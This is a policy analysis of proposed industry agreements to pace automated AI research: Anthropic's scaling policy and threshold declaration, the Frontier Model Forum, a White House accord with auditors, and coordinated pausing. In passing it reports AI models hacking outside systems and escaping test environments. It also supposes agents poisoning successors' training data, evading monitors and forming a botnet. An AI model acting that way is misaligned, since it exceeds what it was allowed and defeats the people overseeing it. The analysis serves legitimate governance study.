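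The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. It also asks how much the company had benefited from people who acted on those promises, such as employees who may have joined because it said it would stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That warning made the promise weaker than many readers took it to be.

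There is still a good case for clauses that depend on what rivals do. A developer that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and Anthropic points out that a careful developer that stops also loses its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

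Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety measures, and to delay development until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't make that argument itself, it has promised to delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic would then not be clearly ahead, and it would not have strong evidence about *all* its rivals. If it had four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all four would do so would be 0.9^4, or about 66%, and a single failure would remove the obligation to match the others. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in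 other cases too, but it has not promised to.

An agreement could still depend on rivals' conduct but change the default. Each lab would follow the rule until an independent assessor confirmed that a named rival had broken it. A newcomer with poor safeguards would then not automatically release other labs from the rule, and no lab could exempt itself on suspicion alone.

### Anthropic's threshold declaration

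The first big test of a threshold for automated research came on November 10, 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

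The threshold that Anthropic declared met is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning two normal years of progress in one. If a lab normally triples both its computing and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, its effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to speed progress up further.

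This is difficult to measure, and Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

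Anyone who wanted to check the November declaration would have had even less evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying that it could speed up other developers. It makes sense to act on forecasts, because by the time test scores confirm an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened. But a rival whose own obligations depended on this threshold would have to trust Anthropic's declaration without being able to check it.

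Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to the measures in the table. The company must complete ambitious security research projects, record and monitor critical AI development, and test Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings. Its own testers must become better at bypassing its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Its risk reports must cover progress on all these measures, and at least one independent outside party must review the reports.

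These are substantial tasks. Anthropic had begun some of them months earlier and had launched the security projects by April. The policy did not require it to pause, reduce AI's share of the research or have people approve more of it. Only the two promises about rivals could have required a delay, and with other labs close behind, Anthropic could easily conclude that neither promise applied. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

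Three weeks later, Anthropic went beyond the policy. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps toward rules he wants in law. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

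This was more than many observers had expected. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the original prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (independent assessors with employee-like access) but would not pace itself in any other way unless the whole industry did. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the waiting period hopelessly short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to accept it too.

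Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, and as of December 2 it still listed the July version of its policy as current. The wait limits the pace of research but not who directs it. Older models can keep choosing and running experiments, and the new model can join them on the fifteenth day.

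## The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

Two existing arrangements among rival labs could include a rule that people must direct AI research, though neither does now. Several labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a permanent industry body in which they already work together on AI safety. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Accord is newer and much thinner than the Forum, but it calls for an outside auditor at every company that signed it.

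### What the Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The six did not include Elon Musk's xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia or any Chinese developer. The founders planned a charter, an advisory board and an executive board. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, they described it as "one vehicle" for discussion and action on safety across companies.

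The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum focuses on severe risks to the public, chiefly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum does not lobby.

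None of these tasks gives the Forum power over its members. It can recommend a practice, but its mission statement mentions no authority to make a standard binding or to inspect or expel a member. Its bylaws may well let the board end a membership, as many trade associations' bylaws do, but the decision would presumably fall to representatives of competing companies, including any that had broken the same rule.

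Suppose one member suspects that another lets AI agents decide which training runs to start. The first lab could ask for an explanation at a meeting, but the Forum's published tasks give nobody the right to see the other lab's records. If that lab refused to open them and the board expelled it, it would lose its place in the discussions and some of its reputation, but it would keep its models, chips and customers. The other members would also lose one of their few regular channels to it.

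Sharing information is probably the most useful thing the Forum does to keep humans in charge of AI research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If an AI agent at one lab learned to slip flawed data into its successor's training, that lab could warn the others before their own agents did the same. But warnings about incidents don't provide a regular account of who makes the decisions at each lab, and a lab that had quietly handed those decisions to AI would have little reason to say so.

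Competition law also makes some exchanges of information riskier than others. A description of how an agent evaded a monitor reveals little about a company's business plans, but a forecast of how fast the company will automate its research could help rivals make their own plans. The members could reduce that risk by having an independent body collect the figures and tell them only whether each lab had complied.

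The Frontier Model Forum's website lists five workstreams, which cover biology, cyber, nuclear risks, AI security and companies' safety frameworks. None is specifically about automated AI research. The frameworks workstream would be the obvious place for it, because the Forum could help the labs that already have thresholds for automated research agree on a common one.

### Who gets into the Forum

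According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. It must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks.

The technical requirement for membership is fairly generous. A frontier model is defined as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A lab releasing a model in December 2026 would have to beat only those in wide use since December 2025 or earlier, so it could qualify while most of a year behind the leader. This range suits an agreement on human direction, because a lab that is slightly behind has a motive to catch up by letting AI run its research.

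The safety requirement keeps the Forum's membership serious but works against wide coverage, because a lab that thinks the dangers are exaggerated may fail to meet it or never apply. A Forum rule would then bind careful labs but not the rival they most worry about. Admitting such a lab would improve coverage but might make it harder for the members to agree on demanding rules.

The Forum could draft, under its existing powers, a common list of decisions reserved for people and a common format for reporting on them. That would define what the labs were promising. To make the promise enforceable, the members would need a separate contract with a right of inspection, a penalty, and someone other than their own representatives to rule on breaches.

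### What the Accord asks of companies

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the White House Accord at a state dinner the week before it was signed, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the dinner was for China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft.

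President Trump signed the document on September 29, 2026, alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and Zuckerberg. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. This matters for a rule on research because both companies build their own models and belong to the Forum.

The Accord's name is misleading because AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed on the same day as the Accord, that replaces the older term with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the Accord uses the phrase in this broad sense. The Accord therefore concerns the frontier models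 that companies train and sell today.

The text is shorter than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** Companies monitor what their models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. Companies also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
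2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent outsider makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** Its directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and see that the company deals with whatever they find.

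Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text but describes the layers as mandatory, which is stronger than the accord's "should". The signatories use firmer language later, declaring that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. Unlike several of the companies' own safety frameworks, the accord has no clause that lets a company relax because a rival has, though a company that faces no penalty has little need for one.

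Nobody can compel a signatory to comply with the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no fines and names no government body to investigate complaints. Auditors report to the company's own directors, and the company doesn't have to show the reports to rivals, officials or the public, so competitors might never learn that a lab had broken its promise.

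The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but this doesn't commit any of them to support a bill. They did promise to meet regularly and update their safety standards and best practices as models improve. The companies could most easily adopt a rule on human direction at these meetings, because they wouldn't have to negotiate a new accord.

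### What an auditor would miss

The Accord is mostly a response to models accessing systems they should not. Mascellino links its language on hacking to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Better controls could catch similar incidents, but they would probably not catch an agent that chose the lab's next research project, because the agent might be doing a job the lab gave it.

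Auditors check whether a control works "as intended," but the Accord lets each company decide what its controls are intended to do. For example, one lab might require a senior researcher to approve every change to a successor model's training, while another might require an AI monitor to scan each change for signs of sabotage. If both controls ran reliably, both labs could receive a clean audit, even though people would be directing the research only at the first.

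The controls also have a gap in timing. They apply "during training and deployment", but labs tend to use their best models for internal research before releasing them. A cautious lab would treat that internal use as deployment, but a less cautious one could argue that deployment begins when customers get access and that the Accord doesn't cover what the lab's agents do in the months before.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar objection to the whole arrangement. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is the most important criticism of the Accord for keeping humans in charge of AI research and development. An honest outside auditor can still check the wrong thing, because the company decides what the auditor sees.

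### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates at first. After the signing, Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By October 4 he had announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

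The task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, which it owns. On December 3 the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out in full:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
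| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor, and a company without one will be embarrassed to say so. The government also has a named official to ask, which the Accord did not provide. But the commitments are still voluntary, and as of December 6 the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

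The order of the deadlines is also slightly awkward. Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, so some auditors may have little to audit against at first. This could help if the auditor identifies gaps before the company settles its standards, but the two could also agree on a standard that the company already meets.

A lab could comply with the whole timetable and still hand its research to AI. By December 31 it could appoint a small safety team, sign a contract with an auditor and publish a roadmap. In January it could adopt a standard under which software scans its agents' activity for hacking and dangerous biology, and its board committee could meet to review the results. On February 1 its agents could choose the next research agenda, rewrite the training data for the next model and accept the results of that model's safety tests, and the timetable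 would not require the auditor to object.

### Adding human direction

The companies would not need to change the Accord's structure to cover human direction. They could add something specific to each layer:

| Layer | Addition for human direction |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | A shared list of reserved decisions, and a technical block on any large training run that no person has approved |
| Internal team | Regular tests of whether the people in charge reject flawed proposals from AI agents |
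| External auditor | One criterion on reserved decisions, with the same wording for all six companies |
| Board committee | Approval of any change to the list, and a duty to tell the other signatories about breaches |

The auditor's criterion is the most important addition, because it would turn a general check on safety controls into a check on who directs the research. With placeholder numbers, it might read:

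> Each quarter, the auditor will select 100 reserved decisions at random and check whether a person made each one, with enough time and information to refuse. The auditor will also compare the lab's list of decisions with its records of training runs to find any decisions missing from the list, and will send the totals to every signatory.

Comparing the list with training records is meant to stop a lab from passing the audit by leaving out its most doubtful decisions. Sending totals to the other signatories deals with a different weakness. Under the Accord, each company currently makes promises about its own technology and has no claim on the others. An audit that only a rival's directors can read does little to reassure a lab that worries about falling behind. With the totals, the lab could check whether its rival was complying without learning which experiments the rival was running.

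The companies would still need to agree on a consequence for breaches. They could start with a modest one, such as public notice of any lab that fails an audit twice, and later move to a contract with financial penalties. Public notice would probably be much easier to agree on in the regular meetings, but it would also deter less.

The six companies may find it difficult to agree on the criterion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already measure automated research in some form. Meta and xAI had no threshold for it in their 2025 frameworks, so they would have more work to do and may see less reason to do it. Nvidia earns most of its money selling chips, including to the other signatories, so a rule that slowed their research could eventually reduce its sales.

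The Forum and the Accord could also work together. The Forum has a mandate to support standards, so it could draft the list of reserved decisions and the reporting format, and the auditors hired under the Accord could apply them. The Forum's six members as of 2024 and the Accord's six signatories make eight companies in all, because four are in both groups. Microsoft and Amazon are only in the Forum, and xAI and Nvidia are only in the Accord. A rule that all eight adopted would cover most of the leading American developers but would not bind any developer in China.

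### Is a voluntary floor a good start?

The signatories present the Accord as modest. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The argument is that rivals who disagree about the dangers can still agree on a minimum, and that it will be easier to ask more of companies once they all have controls, an auditor and a board committee. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, signed on that basis. He told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

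This argument is reasonable. The floor requires the most of the companies that had done least, and those companies would be the hardest to bring into an agreement on human direction. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside review of its risk reports, so an external auditor changes less there than at a company with no such arrangement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considers the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

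On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Critics of self-policing can point to this report. If it is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger, and an internal team like the one in the Accord might have raised the same warnings and been ignored too. The board committee is supposed to prevent this by hearing from the team directly, but directors also answer to shareholders who want the company to win.

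Earlier pledges worked best for steps that were easy to check, such as publishing a safety framework. Hiring an auditor is also easy to check and fairly inexpensive, so the six companies will probably meet the December deadline. It would be much harder for a company to let that auditor report that nobody there understood the previous month's most important training decision.

Supporters of the Accord also disagree about whether it is only a first step. Basu contrasts Amodei, who stressed that it was only a beginning, with David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, who treated the work as finished and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails in the administration, the Accord could make a stronger rule less likely, because officials could respond to calls for one by pointing to the audits already under way.

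The minimum standards due on January 31 will give some indication of who is right. The White House described them as internal standards, so the six companies may each write their own. If the companies adopt the same standards and include automated AI research among the risks, the regular meetings will have produced the kind of common floor that Zuckerberg described. If they produce six different documents about hacking and biological weapons, each lab will still decide for itself how much humans direct its AI research, as it did before the signing.

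## Agreements proposed for automated AI research

Several proposals would require a lab to hold back when a rival's model turns out to be dangerous, which neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the White House Accord does. AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), well before the labs began to talk about pacing. They asked what a developer and its rivals should do if tests show that a new model has a dangerous ability.

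### Pausing together after a failed test

Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers analyze the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

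Suppose a lab finds that its new model can complete an agreed set of AI research projects without human help. The lab stops using the model to build a successor and notifies its rivals. They stop similar work too, even though their own models can't complete the projects, so the first lab doesn't fall behind by testing honestly. If the lab followed only its own safety framework, it would have to stop while its rivals could continue.

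Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions. In the third, developers share one auditor, who tests all their models, and they pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

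Under a simple agreement, if each lab tests its own models in its own way, the lab with the easiest test may never have to pause. A shared auditor would solve this problem, and could also tell the other labs that a model had failed without revealing how the model works. Only a law would bind a lab that refused to take part. Alaga and Schuett considered coordinated pausing promising, but warned of practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

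The scheme is harder to apply to automated research than to other dangers, because nearly everything AI labs do is related to AI research. If a model turns out to be good at designing viruses, rival labs can pause their work on biology and keep improving their models' coding. For a model that turns out to be good at AI research, the labs would have to agree beforehand on which work to pause. They might pause only the use of their best models to design and train successors.

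Coordinated pausing also does not specify who directs the research before a model fails or after the pause ends. The labs could fix part of this by agreeing that a lab may use the model in research again only after naming the people who will choose the lab's research questions and approve its training runs.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic's in-house institute published *When AI builds itself*, in which the company offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Its wording, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", is closer to a forecast than a promise. The offer also depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. These would have to let developers confirm that others around the world had slowed or stopped, and prevent anyone from using the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

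In its offer, Anthropic does not name the rivals whose compliance would count, but it says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. It adds that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but doesn't propose an answer to any of the three.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme gives a rough answer to each. A failed test triggers the pause, the pause ends once agreed safety thresholds are met, and the shared auditor could act as adjudicator. The adjudicator may be the most important of these. One lab might accuse another of training a more capable model during the pause, and the second might reply that the run is safety research. If each lab can decide for itself who is right, the accuser will probably resume its own work, and the others will follow.

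Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex technology. It concedes that such verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long. A conditional offer is still useful because it shows rivals that one leading lab would probably join them, but it can't lead to an agreement until someone settles the conditions.

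### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The lab employees' petition of July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", addresses the US government instead of the labs. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann also signed. More than 1,300 people had signed by August 4, when a Democratic congressman endorsed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026).

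The signatories ask the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The text does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). It also does not commit the signatories' employers to anything. Pachocki and Chen have a great deal of influence over how OpenAI does research, but their signatures do not oblige the company to change it.

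Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Pausing means stepping on the brakes. Pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not without a way to turn it off. This difference helps explain how so many employees of competing labs could sign, since someone who is happy with today's speed can still want protection against a much higher one.

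IFP turned the request into more specific recommendations. It wants the US government to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on similar guidelines for automated research. Governments would do most of this work, so it might take years to affect what labs do.

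A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4 called on all frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate the framework jointly, and independent third parties could verify it. The letter presents the framework as a supplement to government action, which the letter predicts will move more slowly than AI. It is the most direct request for an agreement among the labs, but it leaves the terms to them.

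### Amodei's three steps

Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed some terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

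Amodei says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps:

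1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab lets these outside assessors check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

An industry agreement would belong to the second step. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. His summary of the plan sets no rate of progress, and the word "unchecked" is vague enough that a lab could argue its progress was not unchecked because it had run safety tests, however fast it was moving.

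Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the US and its adversaries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, which puts an agreement on automated research among the most difficult and least likely.

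### Would slowing down cost much?

Amodei argues, in remarks quoted by ABC News, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compares such a limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. He may be right if everyone slows down.

Suppose China is six months behind the US at today's pace of progress. If automated research lets both countries move ten times as fast, China will reach America's current position in about 18 days. If a treaty limits both to twice today's pace, China will need three months. The US keeps its lead under the treaty and has more time to notice if China is catching up.

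The US can lose its lead quickly if China doesn't slow down too. If the US keeps to twice today's pace while China moves at four times today's pace, China gains two months' worth of progress every month and catches up in three months. At ten times today's pace, China catches up in about three weeks. Amodei's claim therefore depends heavily on compliance, and it is weakest when automated research is extremely fast, which is also when a speed limit would do the most good.

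The missile comparison has a similar weakness. A country with enough missiles to retaliate can remain safe even if its adversary hides a few extra. A lab that keeps to the limit on AI research has no obvious equivalent protection, because a secret project that moves faster can overtake it.

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if democratic countries alone slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. An agreement among American labs could therefore safely gain six to twelve months at most, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would probably require China to slow down too.

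Some people think China is further behind. *America First*, by mtslive, starts from the view that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the US could pace AI alone. If the US lead is that large, American labs could slow down considerably without an international treaty. They would still need an agreement with one another because, by Amodei's estimate, they are rarely more than a few months apart.

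### What rival leaders endorsed

The heads of competing labs responded to Amodei's essay within hours. Berkowitz reports what each of them posted on September 12:

- **Elon Musk of SpaceX** quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." He had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.
- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- **Demis Hassabis**, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through".

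Musk's endorsement was the broadest but the least specific, because he didn't say which parts of a 3,800-word essay he would apply to his own company. Hassabis endorsed a direction and openly left the terms to be decided later. Koray Kavukcuoglu, rather than Hassabis, now runs Google DeepMind from day to day.

Altman went further on embedded evaluators, calling them a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would follow Anthropic in accepting them, according to ABC News. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. In July he had told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition.

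The three posts contain no maximum rate of progress, no test that would trigger a slowdown, no promise to hold back a model and nothing about who should direct AI research. Musk, Altman and Hassabis could all have been sincere and still have disagreed about all the terms of a contract.

### Can it work, and who would benefit?

Five months earlier, Grace (2026) had asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordination was supposed to be so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and she thought the problem should be fairly tractable for four such powerful people. In September all four agreed in public on the same day. Seventeen days later their companies signed the White House Accord, but it doesn't limit the speed of AI progress.

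Pacing is difficult partly because the labs have no accepted way to measure speed, and partly because many people in the industry and the government oppose it. Parekh recalls that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's plan and that Washington then called it a hoax. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who later welcomed the Accord, was among those who argued that a slowdown would help adversaries catch up. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, it would prove their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape regulation in their own favor.

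The government could greatly reduce some of these problems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could already require American companies to pace development, with little preparation. The current administration is unlikely to do so. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could be unreceptive to a bill.

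Critics also suspect Anthropic of self-interest. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its June offer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading lab could gain from an equal slowdown, as in the earlier example, where the leader's advantage grew from 18 days to three months.

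This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. Altman endorsed pacing too, although his company was behind. He may have thought a slowdown would also restrain the leader, or worried about the risks, or both. Karpf mainly questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei has since moved some way toward Karpf's view, and Stanton reports that he warned in November against trusting big tech companies to regulate themselves.

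By December, Anthropic had begun to give something up by pacing before its rivals had to follow, which made the critics' suspicions easier to answer.

### What the labs had done by December

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. It also waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. This is the first limit from these proposals that directly affects automated research, though safety and security teams can use the model immediately, according to Parekh.

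The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the six-week delay to its next model's main training if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Staff used part of the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical employees, including some senior leaders of capabilities research, are moving to safety and security work.

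A six-week delay matters to a lab whose lead over its American rivals is rarely more than a few months. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait would set a lab back much less. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the most dangerous levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months.

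Those totals are upper limits, because older models can continue the research during each wait. The voluntary version therefore falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said was needed. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days might come close, but it could use up the whole American lead if Chinese developers did not wait as well. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

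Anthropic adopted these measures on its own. OpenAI had said it would accept embedded evaluators. It also put off going public in 2026 because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors under the White House timetable, but the auditors will not slow the companies' research or keep people in charge of it.

### Limiting speed and keeping people in charge

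Most of these proposals would affect how fast AI research moves. Only the Beijing scientists' red line of 2024 says that people must take part in it:

| Proposal | What it would limit | Would people have to direct the research? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line, 2024 | AI systems improving themselves or building equally capable ones | Partly: it requires human approval and assistance but sets no minimum |
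| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Research after a model fails a test | No, unless labs make it a condition for resuming |
| Anthropic's offer, June 2026 | Frontier development, if rivals verifiably slow down too | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for tools | No |
| New York letter, September 2026 | The pace of frontier development, on terms the labs negotiate | Only if the labs add it |
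| Amodei's speed limit, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve the next one, for 60 to 90 days | No |

The red line is vague about what counts as human approval, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also notes. The other proposals mostly avoid that problem because it is much easier to check whether a company kept to a schedule than whether a human made a decision. But they leave out human approval, the part of the promise that matters most for keeping humans directing the research.

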